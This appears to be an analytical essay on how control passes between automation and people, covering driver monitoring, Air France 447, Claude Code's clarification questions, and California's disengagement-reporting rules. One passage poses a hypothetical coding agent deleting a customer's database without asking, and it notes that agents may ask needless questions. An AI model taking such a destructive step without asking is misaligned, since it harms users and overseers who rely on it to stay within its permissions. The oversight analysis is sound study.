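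These were false alarms about hands, but not necessarily about attention, since a driver with one hand on the wheel may be reading a phone. The share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. This is more likely because drivers were taking their hands off the wheel more often, which made more of the reminders correct, than because the sensor improved.

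The sensor also registered actions that were poor evidence of attention. Drivers ended 554 reminders by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, and 126 by nudging the steering wheel with a knee or another body part. They had both hands off the wheel for about 35% of the ten seconds after a first-level reminder. Some of the Tesla users Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed had hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand. Mueller and colleagues examined only the periods around reminders, so they could not measure how much inattention the system missed.

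Cameras can check where a driver is looking, but they also miss distraction. In March 2026, the NTSB (2026), the US crash investigation agency, named the limitations of driver monitoring as a safety issue in two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system for supervised driving. According to WardsAuto, the agency found that the monitoring missed glances away from the road and could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or using a phone.

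Drivers can even be wrong about whether the automation is on. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, an experimenter asked a Tesla driver to turn Autopilot back on, and the driver replied, "Oh, it's not on? I thought it was on." The car's software has the advantage here because it records its own mode. The driver has the advantage in situations the designers did not anticipate. A driver can notice that the car is behaving oddly without a list of what to look for, whereas the driver-monitoring system checks only for the signs its designers selected.

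The lapses that the car and the driver watch for in each other also differ greatly in frequency. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a group of Volvo drivers who were distracted more than 30% of the time while using partial automation. Dangerous errors by the automation are much rarer. Suppose the car and the driver each detect 80% of the other's lapses and raise a false alarm in 10% of normal moments.

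| In 1,000 moments | Lapses | Lapses detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car watches a driver who is distracted 30% of the time | 300 | 240 | 70 |
| Driver watches a car that errs once | 1 | 0.8 | 100 |

Most of the car's alarms would be correct and nearly all of the driver's would be false, so their judgements would not be equally useful even if they were equally accurate. The invented figures may also overstate the driver's accuracy, because it can be hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens.

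### Whether a system can recognize its own failures

Nordhoff uses "silent failures" for unexpected disengagements that drivers cannot explain. The term also suits failures in which the automation neither warns the driver nor switches off. These are more dangerous because a driver who receives an unexplained takeover request at least knows that something has changed.

The BlueCruise crashes appear to be failures of the second kind. In both, the car hit stopped vehicles, and CNN (2026) reports that neither the driver nor the automation braked or tried to steer around them. The driver and the automation were each supposed to make up for the other's mistakes, but both failed at the same time.

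A model with two judges can easily underestimate how often both miss the same hazard. Suppose the driver and the automation each miss one stopped vehicle in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same vehicle once in 10,000. But a driver who relies on the automation may look away more. If that driver misses 30 vehicles in 100, both will miss the same vehicle 30 times in 10,000, although the software is no worse. The NTSB concluded that the driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired by alcohol and distracted, probably by a phone, and that the distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation.

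People are not reliable judges of their own fitness either. Drunk drivers often think they can drive, and in Favaro and colleagues' simulator study, nearly all participants called their takeover successful although most of the cars had left their lane. The automation can therefore match people without assessing its own fitness perfectly, but it needs some way to detect that its information is wrong. A common method is to compare several sensors. Its strengths and weaknesses are clearest in aviation, where investigators have examined one such disengagement in great detail.

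### The autopilot on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators (BEA), explains why the autopilot disconnected.

The aircraft had three separate systems for calculating airspeed from air pressure. The autopilot's computers compared the three results and rejected any that differed too much from the other two. The autopilot could stay on only if at least two sets of data were valid. Ice crystals probably blocked the pressure probes, and two of the speeds fell within about two seconds. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later.

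The check worked as intended, detecting almost at once that the speeds were unreliable. However, it detects disagreement between the sensors, which is not quite the same as error. In an example from the BEA, ice reduces an indicated speed from 272 knots to 97. If two probes froze in the same way and the third stayed clear, the computer would have two readings of 97 and one of 272, and it would reject the correct one.

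Similar errors had already occurred. BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on related Airbus aircraft. The autopilot disconnected by itself in all of them, and in seven the crew switched an autopilot back on. In two of those seven, the autopilot came back on while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. Automatic thrust control stayed on in two of the 13 cases, and the engines' fan speed varied between 48% and 100%.

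A self-check can also suppress a correct warning. The stall warning on Air France 447 depended on sensors that need enough airflow to work, so its designers disabled it when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. The aircraft was stalling so severely that the sensor readings became invalid and the warning stopped. It started again when a reading became valid, and twice this coincided with the pilot pulling the nose up, the wrong response to a stall. A pilot could easily have concluded that pulling up had caused the problem, although BEA does not establish that this pilot did.

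The automation's messages also explained its failure poorly. They showed that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that the flight controls had changed mode, but none identified the rejected airspeeds as the cause. A human pilot handing over the controls could have said that the speeds no longer made sense. The two co-pilots did notice that they had lost reliable speeds but did not connect this with the correct procedure.

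### Whether the automation weighed the alternatives

In Lu and colleagues' framework, the autopilot's disconnection would be a mandatory transition. The rule for disconnecting depended on whether the data were valid and took no account of the crew. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the two co-pilots had little preparation for flying by hand at high altitude. A human colleague might have considered this before handing over control.

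It is less clear that considering them would have changed the result. BEA warns that an autopilot using falsely low speeds could move the control surfaces in ways unsuited to the aircraft's real speed, so keeping it engaged could have been dangerous. The disconnection also left the pilots with a manageable aircraft. In BEA's simulation of the first minute without pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

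Nordhoff's rule, under which automation hands over when it is less reliable than the human, might well have produced the same disconnection. In the 13 earlier cases, every aircraft stayed within its safe flight limits, so an autopilot that estimated the crew's reliability from that record would have rated it highly. To do better, it would have needed to predict how these two pilots would react to this surprise, which is much harder than estimating how crews usually perform.

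Following rules does not separate machines from people, either. BEA explains that pilots should rehearse some emergency actions until they become reflexes that require no deeper understanding of the problem. A pilot who switches off the autopilot by reflex is following a rule too. The difference is that the same pilot could also switch it off to practise flying by hand, whereas the autopilot's rules included no such reason to disconnect.

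### Coding agents that stop to ask

AI agents are AI systems with tools for taking actions such as running programs. They are a harder case for Lu and colleagues' distinction because engineers do not write a rule for each decision an agent makes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to consult its user and how often the user interrupts it.

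Anthropic measured Claude Code's work in turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The researchers compared questions with interruptions across 500,000 interactive sessions, using a Claude model to rate each task's complexity. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted.

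Users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Yet experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step more often, in more than 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions. According to Anthropic, this is because experienced users stop checking every action in advance and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users who interrupt more don't necessarily trust the agent less. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

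The researchers also had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common reasons the agent stopped, each with its closest match in Lu and colleagues' terms.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Optional or mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Optional, if it could have picked one |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Mandatory if only the user could get them |
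| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Optional, if a reasonable guess was possible |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Mandatory |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Mandatory if the settings required it |

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In 7% of interruptions, they wanted to take the next step themselves.

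Only that last group clearly resembles a driver's takeover. When Claude Code asks which of two approaches to use, the user chooses and the agent usually goes back to writing the code, so the user has gained control of the plan but not of the programming. Most of the agent's questions are therefore closer to consultations than disengagements, though a question becomes a disengagement if the user decides to finish the job by hand.

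Whether any of these stops are optional depends on how "optional" is defined. Anthropic describes Claude as choosing to seek guidance when it could have continued. If the agent had two workable approaches and permission to use either, nothing compelled it to stop, which meets part of Lu and colleagues' definition. But their definition also requires a preference, and the counts provide no evidence of one.

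A sceptic can add that Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so the company has put the rule into the software through training. This is a reasonable objection, but it treats any learned habit as a rule. A junior programmer may also ask for help because a manager taught them to, and we would still say that they could have carried on. Lu and colleagues' argument works well for a traffic-jam assistant with a 30-second limit, where an engineer can point to the rule. It is much weaker for an agent whose developers cannot list in advance the situations in which it will stop. "Optional" is a fair description of stops that no instruction, permission setting or missing resource required, though inferring free will from them would be an overstatement.

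The data are less convincing as evidence that the agent recognizes its own mistakes. Complex tasks involve more choices that the user should make, so even an agent with no sense of its own uncertainty might ask more questions about them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A better test would copy each session at the moment the agent stops and tell one copy to continue without an answer. If the copies that continued usually produced what the user wanted, the questions were mostly unnecessary. Researchers would also need to check sessions in which the agent did not ask, to find failures it didn't flag.

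Giving up control is also much easier for a coding agent than for a car. Unfinished code can usually wait an hour, but a car keeps moving. A system that gives up control whenever it is uncertain could therefore be helpful in programming but dangerous on a motorway.

### Equal in a model, unequal in ability and responsibility

Treating the two parties as equals is useful when a researcher wants to model how they affect each other. Each can be modelled as receiving information, comparing it with some standard, and either continuing or ending the arrangement. Unlike the trust models, such a model can include the traffic-jam assistant that switches off because a trusting driver has let go of the wheel.

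Nordhoff and De Winter's reason for calling the driver and the automation equivalent supports modelling them in the same form, but not with the same contents. A driver's standard can change with tiredness, a nervous passenger or a memory of yesterday's drive, while a fixed limit in the car's software changes only when somebody updates it. The researcher also has to allow for the driver making more errors as the automation improves.

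*Adaptive automation* contrasts two ways for a car to respond to distraction. With backup automation, the human drives and the car takes over if the human looks away. With forced manual driving, the car drives and makes a distracted human take over. The paper acknowledges that forced manual driving seems unsafe, but notes that it roughly matches the path the car industry has followed. Like Tesla's lockouts, forced manual driving is easier to justify as a way of enforcing the driver's duties than as a judgement about who is more able to drive.

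The comparison with a human fails most clearly on responsibility. Engineers chose the rule that disconnected Air France 447's autopilot and, unlike the autopilot, could explain and defend it afterwards. Calling the autopilot an agent is harmless as long as it does not hide the engineers' part in the decision. With a coding agent, there may be no such rule. If Claude Code deletes a customer's database without asking, nobody at Anthropic will have written an instruction not to ask, but the company still trained the model, and the user may have chosen to let it act without approval.

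## What should be recorded and reported when control changes hands?

Companies testing automated cars in California had to report their disengagements every year from 2014. In April 2026, the state replaced that requirement with a narrower one, under which a company reports a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure. The change removes many uninformative events from the record, but it also lets the company decide what caused a takeover before anyone outside hears about it.

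### California's annual disengagement reports

Every company with a permit to test on California's public roads, with or without a driver in the car, had to file an annual disengagement report. Each report covered December to November and was due on 1 January. California DMV's *Express Terms*, which prints the old reporting rule together with proposed changes, lists the required contents. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the party that initiated the disengagement and a plain-language description of what caused it. The company also gave the miles each car had driven in automated mode each month.

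With a test driver in the car, the old rule counted a disengagement only if the technology detected a failure or if "safe operation" required the driver to take over immediately. Switching the system off to park for lunch did not have to be reported. The department later described the rule more broadly than it was written, as covering any deactivation, including routine ones.

In practice, companies had a lot of freedom to decide what safe operation required. Waymo, for example, left out takeovers that its simulations showed to be harmless. Because companies reported takeovers differently, a total across companies is a poor measure of how the cars performed.

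According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), the disengagement reports also excluded simulations, private roads, testing in other states, any system below Level 3, and cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a company to run a service outside the testing programme. A robotaxi company could therefore stop reporting disengagements for its commercial trips just as those trips became common. According to LegiPlex, a state bill, AB 3061, would have extended the reports to deployed cars from July 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

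The reports the department released in February 2026 cover more than 9 million test miles and are probably the last full set. The department warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### Miles per disengagement as a measure of safety

Dividing test miles by disengagements gives a simple score. People wanted one because disengagements are common enough to count within weeks, while serious crashes are too rare to measure safety quickly. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so if the cars were as safe as average drivers, we would expect only about 0.1 deaths in 9 million test miles.

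However, the score depends heavily on where the cars drive. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. Their cars do equally well on motorways, but Company B's cars go twice as far between disengagements on city streets.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Miles per disengagement on motorways | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Street miles | 10,000 | 90,000 |
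| Miles per disengagement on streets | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total disengagements | 29 | 91 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | 3,448 | 1,099 |

Company A looks three times better, although its cars are worse on streets and no better on motorways. Scoring each type of road separately would correct this. In its letter *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), the county's transport planning agency asked for mileage by place, road type and time of day for this reason.

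Breaking disengagements down by road cannot correct for differences in how readily test drivers take over. Suppose two companies run identical software over the same 100,000 miles and meet the same 500 doubtful moments. In ten of these, the car will hit something unless the driver acts. One company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and the other tells them to wait until the danger is clear.

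| Policy | Takeovers | Collisions prevented | Collisions | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over at the first doubt | 500 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Wait until the danger is clear | 50 | 9 | 1 | 2,000 |

Only the cautious company avoided a crash, yet it scores ten times worse with the same software. A manager can improve the score overnight by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, whereas improving the software takes months. Publishing the score therefore rewards companies for putting other road users at risk.

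### Whether disengagements predict crashes

Crash research gives the score limited support. Some disengagements are clearly near misses, as Google's simulations of its test drivers' takeovers indicated, but Google had chosen those takeovers because it judged them necessary for safety.

Dixit and colleagues found that crashes correlated closely with automated miles. One would expect this whether or not disengagements are informative, because a company that drives more will tend to have more crashes and more disengagements. A useful test, which none of the California studies ran, would compare companies' disengagement rates during testing with their later crash rates, on similar roads and with similar instructions to test drivers.

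Long testing can also miss serious defects. SFCTA points to Cruise, a robotaxi company whose fleet had driven millions of test miles before one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. SFCTA still wanted the state to keep disengagement rates, alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilizations.

If a company keeps its routes and its instructions to drivers the same, a fall in its disengagement rate is some evidence that its software has improved. Using the rate to rank companies is much harder to defend.

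### The rules adopted in April 2026

The department first planned to ask for more detail about disengagements. Its April 2025 draft required monthly reports and included any takeover the test driver thought appropriate. Companies would have named the initiator, chosen a primary cause from a list, added any secondary cause, and reported what happened next. They would also have given the software version, so researchers could have seen whether an update helped.

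Industry opposed this plan and proposed reporting system failures instead. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied the revised draft of December 2025, California DMV accepted the argument that the reports would otherwise contain too many routine events. It went further in the final statement of reasons, writing that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that the new data would reflect real performance problems instead of "conservative safety practices".

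California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* sets out five kinds of report for test vehicles. The state adopted the regulations on 28 April 2026.

| Report | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each takeover by a test driver in response to a system failure | Monthly, around the 15th |
| Immobilizations | Each time a driverless car gets stuck in a travel lane and needs manual intervention | Monthly, around the 15th |
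| Hard braking | Each time the automation brakes above a set threshold | Monthly, by the 30th |
| Miles | Each car's miles in automated mode, separated by type of permit | Monthly, around the 15th |
| Crashes | Crashes in California that the federal crash-reporting order covers | As in the federal order |

The first four duties begin 120 days after the regulations take effect, which is 26 August 2026 if counted from the day of adoption. The crash-reporting section has no such delay. A company with nothing to report in one of these categories must say so.

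A report of a system failure gives the date, time and coordinates, and describes the underlying cause, such as software, hardware, weather, construction or the actions of other road users. A report of an immobilization is more detailed and includes how long the car was stopped, how people moved it, and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle.

An event meets the braking threshold when the automation slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h), brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and does so on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A car braking just above the required rate would take about 0.6 seconds to lose that much speed. The April 2025 draft did not include the speed-limit condition. The department added it because it thought unexpected braking was more likely to cause a collision on faster roads and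 wanted fewer reports of harmless braking.

The regulations also reduce an important gap in the old system by extending reports of system failures, immobilizations and miles to deployed vehicles, according to the department's February 2026 outline. Inside Global Tech notes that the new regulations don't change robotaxi companies' separate duties to the California Public Utilities Commission.

### Objections from San Francisco

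The city's transport agency objected to several of these definitions before the state adopted them. SFMTA's *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025) did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagement reports, but it called the new category of system failures "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one. The agency asked the department to publish the reporting templates so that outsiders could judge whether the definitions in them would make the reports more consistent.

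SFMTA's objection to the braking rule is easier to check. Apart from its freeways, San Francisco has almost no roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, so the rule would miss nearly all hard braking on the city's streets. The city had hosted more automated driving than anywhere else in California, and a car travelling below 35 mph can still kill a pedestrian. SFMTA suggested that companies at least report hard braking involving a possible conflict with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, whatever the speed limit. This would add the events that matter most in a city and keep out most harmless braking, but the final rule does not include it.

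The agency also worried about cars that stop and wait for remote help. A company might say that such a car is not immobilized, even if it waits for 20 minutes, because it can still continue its journey. According to SFMTA, emergency crews have waited up to 90 minutes for company staff to reach a stopped car.

The monthly mileage reports do not break down miles by city. Suppose a company reports 20 immobilizations in San Francisco and five in Los Angeles. Without the miles driven in each city, nobody can tell whether its cars get stuck more often per mile in San Francisco or drive more miles there.

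### Deciding the cause before reporting

Under the old system, a company reported a takeover and researchers could then argue about its cause. Now the company has to decide the cause first, because the cause determines whether it reports the takeover. If it decides that nothing failed, outsiders will usually not know that the takeover happened.

The definition of a system failure is ambiguous. It requires a "malfunction" that prevents the automation from driving reliably "on a sustained basis", which suggests that something must be broken. But it also includes "degraded or inhibited" performance, which could cover working software that misjudges the road.

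The German van that Seegert and colleagues tested had 30 takeovers. If these had happened in California, a company could have reported either three or 24 of them.

| Cause, according to the researchers | Takeovers | Reported if something must be broken | Reported if poor performance counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Planning | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Over-cautious driver | 6 | 0 | 0 |
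| Hardware | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Localization | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **30** | **3** | **24** |

On the narrow reading, the company would not report the time the van accelerated toward a bus. The department probably did not intend this, since its list of causes includes weather and other road users as well as broken parts. But the choice of reading could affect most of the data, because in the 2021 California reports, working software that misjudged the road caused far more disengagements than faults did.

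Either reading leaves out the six over-cautious takeovers. This helps when counting failures in the driving software, but it removes data useful for studying why people take over or for improving what the car shows the driver.

The new rule does remove the old penalty for caution. If a system failure caused each of the ten moments in the earlier example when the car was about to hit something, the cautious company would now report ten takeovers instead of 500. The other company would report nine takeovers and a crash.

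However, the rule may now make a cautious company look too good. A driver who acts early can prevent a failure from becoming visible. If this happened in four of the ten cases, the company could honestly find no failure in those four and report only six. Simulating what the car would have done might reveal those four failures, but the rule does not require it. The rule does forbid companies to leave out a known failure because a simulation suggests it would have been harmless.

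Some takeovers will not appear in any of the reports. The braking rule covers only braking by the automation. If a test driver brakes hard for a cyclist and the company considers this a precaution, it has neither a braking event nor a system failure to report. The required fields also omit the initiator, which the old reports included, so a reader cannot tell whether the car requested the takeover or the driver noticed the failure unaided.

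The department can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data about a failure and can investigate incidents that the public or other agencies report. These powers help once the department knows about an event, but it is unlikely to hear about a quiet takeover that the company has classified as a precaution.

### The federal crash-reporting order

The US federal order avoids most of this difficulty by basing the reporting requirement on timing instead of cause. Under the June 2025 version, a company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company does not first have to decide whether the automation failed or who was responsible.

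The 30-second window prevents a late disengagement from removing a crash from the data. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in that time, so the rule would still apply if the driver took over at the start of the roadworks and hit a cone near the end. The window also captures crashes that the automation did little to cause, such as a lorry running into an automated car at a red light. Because investigators cannot examine a crash that nobody reported, it is better to collect these crashes and exclude them later.

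Unlike California's reports, the federal order covers supervised driving automation as well as automated driving systems, though it requires reports of fewer types of crash for supervised systems. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days. California has adopted the order's June 2025 requirements and will keep them even if the federal government withdraws the order.

The order's main limitation is that it requires reports only after a crash. If a driver takes over just in time, the takeover does not have to be reported, although it may reveal the same defect as a collision would have. Companies are also hard to compare, because a manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically will learn about more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.

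### The UN rules on recording

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires a recorder that logs each activation and deactivation, whether or not anything goes wrong. For a deactivation, it stores whether the driver used the off switch, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator. It also logs transition demands, emergency manoeuvres, severe failures and detected collisions.

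The recorder stores a reason for each transition demand, which may be a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a detected failure. This separates the initiator from the trigger fairly well when the car starts the transition. When the driver starts it, the entry shows which control the driver used but not the reason for the transition.

The recorded times can also be coarse, because the regulation requires them to be accurate only to within one second. Entries with the same time must still show the order in which they occurred. In the roadworks example, a recorder that meets only the minimum standard might give the same time to the driver's grip and to the switch-off 0.4 seconds later. Its records could establish who was driving a minute before a crash, but they would not be precise enough to study how a driver took over.

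The UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving systems covers a much wider range of vehicles than those with lane-keeping systems. It combines recording in the car with a requirement that manufacturers monitor their vehicles in use and report safety problems to the authorities. This is closer to what regulators need than recording alone, because a recording that stays in the car helps only someone who has a reason to look for it.

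For the car in the roadworks, these rules would produce very different records, depending on the type of automation.

| Rule | Owner's car at Level 2 | Comparable car at Level 3 or above |
|---|---|---|
| California's former reports | Not covered | Reported in testing, if safety required the takeover |
| California's new reports | Not covered | Reported in testing, if the company finds a system failure |
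| Federal crash-reporting order | Not reported, because there was no crash | Not reported, because there was no crash |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Not covered | Logged as a steering override, if the car has an approved lane-keeping system |

The car in the example is Level 2, so none of the four rules would require anyone to record or report what happened beside the cones.

### A minimal record of each disengagement

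A more useful record would store what the car can measure for every disengagement and add judgements about the cause afterwards. It needs a few fields, most of which come from the five accounts of disengagement. The classification by initiator requires recording who started the change and the state of both parties before and after it. The decision models add the trigger and what the driver believed. The fault account adds the environment, the automation's internal state, and a simulation of what would have happened without the takeover. Nordhoff's framework adds the passenger and any warning the car gave the driver.

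Under shared control, the steering forces may be worth recording continuously, because the switch-off time alone doesn't show how the driver and the automation struggled over the steering beforehand. The recording could run from ten seconds before the switch-off to ten seconds after, as Wang and Zhou's clips do.

For the roadworks example, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | How to obtain it |
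|---|---|---|
| First input | Steering force crosses the threshold 0.4 seconds before switch-off | Steering sensor |
| Switch-off time | Zero on the record's clock | Software log |
| Initiator | Driver, through the override rule; intention unknown | Software log, then the driver's answer |
| Trigger | The drift, the passenger's gasp or both | Video, then the driver's answer |
| Driver's state | Before: supervising, attention unknown. After: steering and controlling speed | Driver monitoring and software log |
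| Automation's state | Before: steering and controlling speed, no warning given. After: off | Software log |
| Environment | Roadworks, faded markings, cones, passenger present | Cameras, map and seat sensor |
| Counterfactual result | Unknown until someone runs a simulation | Replay with the driver's input removed |

Three of these entries contain the word "unknown" and the trigger is uncertain, but this record is more accurate than "driver takeover" alone. If the form made the company choose one cause, the record would be tidier, but an engineer might then repair the lane detection when the driver had only reacted to the gasp. Asking the driver a short question soon after the event could settle some of the uncertainty. The answer should stay separate from the sensor data, since a startled person may not know why they grabbed the wheel.

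The counterfactual entry should include the assumptions behind it so that somebody else can check the result. For example, it should read "no collision within ten seconds, assuming that the cones are where the cameras detected them" rather than "takeover unnecessary".

Companies would reasonably object to the amount of work this record would require. The department dropped a requirement to describe the causes of each braking event partly because people would have had to review the events by hand. Software can fill in most of this record automatically, including the times, forces, system states and location. Only the trigger, the driver's intention and the counterfactual need much human effort, and a company could investigate those for a sample of events.

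Owners' cars would produce too many records for a regulator to collect. If a million cars each disengaged five times a day, they would produce 5 million records daily, many showing only a driver turning into a side street. The records would also reveal where people go and whom they travel with. Manufacturers could keep the records in the car for a limited time and send regulators only totals and a random sample without names or exact locations.

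For test cars, regulators could require a company to keep every record and report how many takeovers it classified as failures and how many as precautions. An inspector could check a random sample of the precautions. Suppose a company classifies 490 takeovers as precautions, but 49 of them were responses to system failures. A sample of 50 would contain about five of those 49 on average, and the chance of it containing none is below 1%. The company would still be the first to judge the cause of each takeover, but the checks would give it good reason to judge honestly.

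## What the frameworks change in design

The engineer in the roadworks example had to set the force threshold without knowing whether a driver would reach it deliberately or in fright. The frameworks suggest different ways to make this and similar design choices. Regulators have written some of these ideas into rules, and researchers have tested a few on drivers.

### How hard the driver must pull

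A low override threshold lets a driver switch off the automatic steering by accident, while a high one forces a driver who wants to take over to steer hard against it. For supervised driving automation, UN Regulation No. 171 requires that a driver be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force. On a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, that is 9.5 Nm, nearly five times the 2 Nm that switched off the automation in van Dintel's simulator. This limit rules out only thresholds that are too high, so it would not prevent the accidental switch-offs that NHTSA found in 55 Autopilot crashes.

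For Level 3 cars, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a threshold for driver input to prevent accidental overrides. The threshold must combine a force with a duration, so that a brief knock does not count, and manufacturers choose the numbers. It must also vary with the driver's attentiveness, which the car judges from gaze or head movement. If the driver's input is about to cause a collision, the car may weaken or ignore it.

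These rules fit Nordhoff's account well, because the car assesses the driver before giving up the steering. They would help less in the roadworks, where the startled driver may have been looking straight at the road. Requiring the force to last longer might help more. If the system waited for one second of force instead of 0.4, a driver who relaxed within that second would keep the automation, but a car drifting sideways at half a metre per second would move another 30 cm before a driver who wanted control got it.

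Shared control and STPA both give designers reason to change what happens when the driver crosses the threshold. A driver who pulls hard on the wheel may not want to do all the steering from then on. Regulation No. 171 allows the system to stay on during an override, as long as the driver's input has priority.

A survey of 1,260 owners supports this approach. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners whose systems stay on while they steer were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would leave the wheel alone when most people would feel uneasy. Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may avoid intervening if they have to reactivate the system each time. The survey recorded what owners said they would do, and Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers. Still, together with NHTSA's crash evidence, the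 survey is a good reason to let the steering assistance resume after a small correction, although no single force threshold can separate every startled grip from every deliberate one.

### How the automation lets go

When a Level 3 system needs the driver to take over, UN Regulation No. 157 sets out a minimum sequence.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, blocks films and other non-driving activities on its own screens, and keeps driving |
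| By 4 seconds | Strengthens the warning and adds a vibration or similar physical signal |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to bring itself to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared |
| At standstill | Switches the system off and keeps the hazard lights on |

The car may begin stopping immediately after a severe failure. Otherwise, if it does not slow down during the first ten seconds, it needs at least 200 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 520 metres from 130 km/h. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

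Roadworks and missing lane markings count as unplanned events, so the car must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects them. If it first detects the cones from 100 metres away at 60 km/h, it will reach them in six seconds unless it slows down. The automation may therefore have to drive through the start of the roadworks before the driver takes over.

The car must wait at least ten seconds before it ends the handover attempt, but the driver may get less time than that to prepare, because the system switches off sooner if the driver takes hold of the wheel and appears attentive. Drivers in Maggi's study took about ten seconds to be ready for a lane change, so a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds may pass the car's check long before understanding the traffic.

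One remedy is for the car to keep helping after the driver's first input. The regulation forbids the car from switching automatically to another system that steers or controls speed continuously, but it allows corrective steering that fades out as the driver gets used to the task. Maggi's results suggest that this help should depend on who started the transition, because strong assistance was better suited to drivers whom the car had asked to take over than to those who had chosen to. Who started the transition seems a sensible basis for deciding how quickly the assistance should fade, although it is a poor guide to risk.

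### When the driver stops paying attention

If the trust models are right, drivers who trust a system too much will stop watching the road. If the system then switches off, the driver will not be ready to take over. Under the original 2024 version of Regulation No. 171, a supervised system must instead warn the driver in stages and, if the driver does not respond, bring the car to a stop. The table gives the latest permitted times for these steps at speeds above 10 km/h.

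| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Stronger request | 15 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Instruction to take over immediately | Not specified | 13 seconds |
| Car begins its response to an unavailable driver | 25 seconds | 18 seconds |

The first hands-on request may come up to five seconds later if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A driver could therefore have both hands off the wheel for 30 seconds before the car begins to stop.

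Older systems varied much more. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018) used owners' videos to time Tesla's warnings. The car began slowing about 30 seconds after its first warning and turned on its hazard lights seven seconds later. Volvo's system appeared to give a single warning with no escalation, and Infiniti's did not appear to react to inattention. More recently, IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many systems lacked reminders early or forceful enough to rouse a driver whose mind was wandering.

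Drivers respond to reminders, but they are not necessarily attentive the rest of the time. In the month-long study of 14 new Autopilot users, only 72 of the 3,858 warnings (less than 2%) escalated because the driver had not responded fast enough, according to Teslarati. Many drivers had learned the timing of the reminders well enough to prevent escalation, and IIHS found that some used this skill to carry on with distracting activities. Such learning is consistent with Nordhoff's account. A fixed interval between reminders is easy to learn, so a system that responded to where the driver was looking would probably be harder to evade.

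The evidence on slowing down and lockouts is weaker. In the Autopilot study, the slowdown led to the lockout, so the results cannot separate their effects, and most of the lockouts involved a single driver. A survey of frequent users covered more cases in less detail. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that around 40% of people using Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise said their system had at some point switched off and would not reactivate. Some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout, and a driver who mistakes a penalty for a technical problem is unlikely to learn much from it.

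Regulation No. 171 requires a lockout, at minimum, when prolonged inattention has triggered the stopping response more than once, and the lockout lasts until the next engine start. George McGee's repeated lockouts before the Benavides crash suggest that this may not deter a determined driver. Slowing to a stop is a reasonable response to immediate danger, even if it teaches the driver nothing. To justify lockouts, researchers would need to show that drivers pay more attention on later trips.

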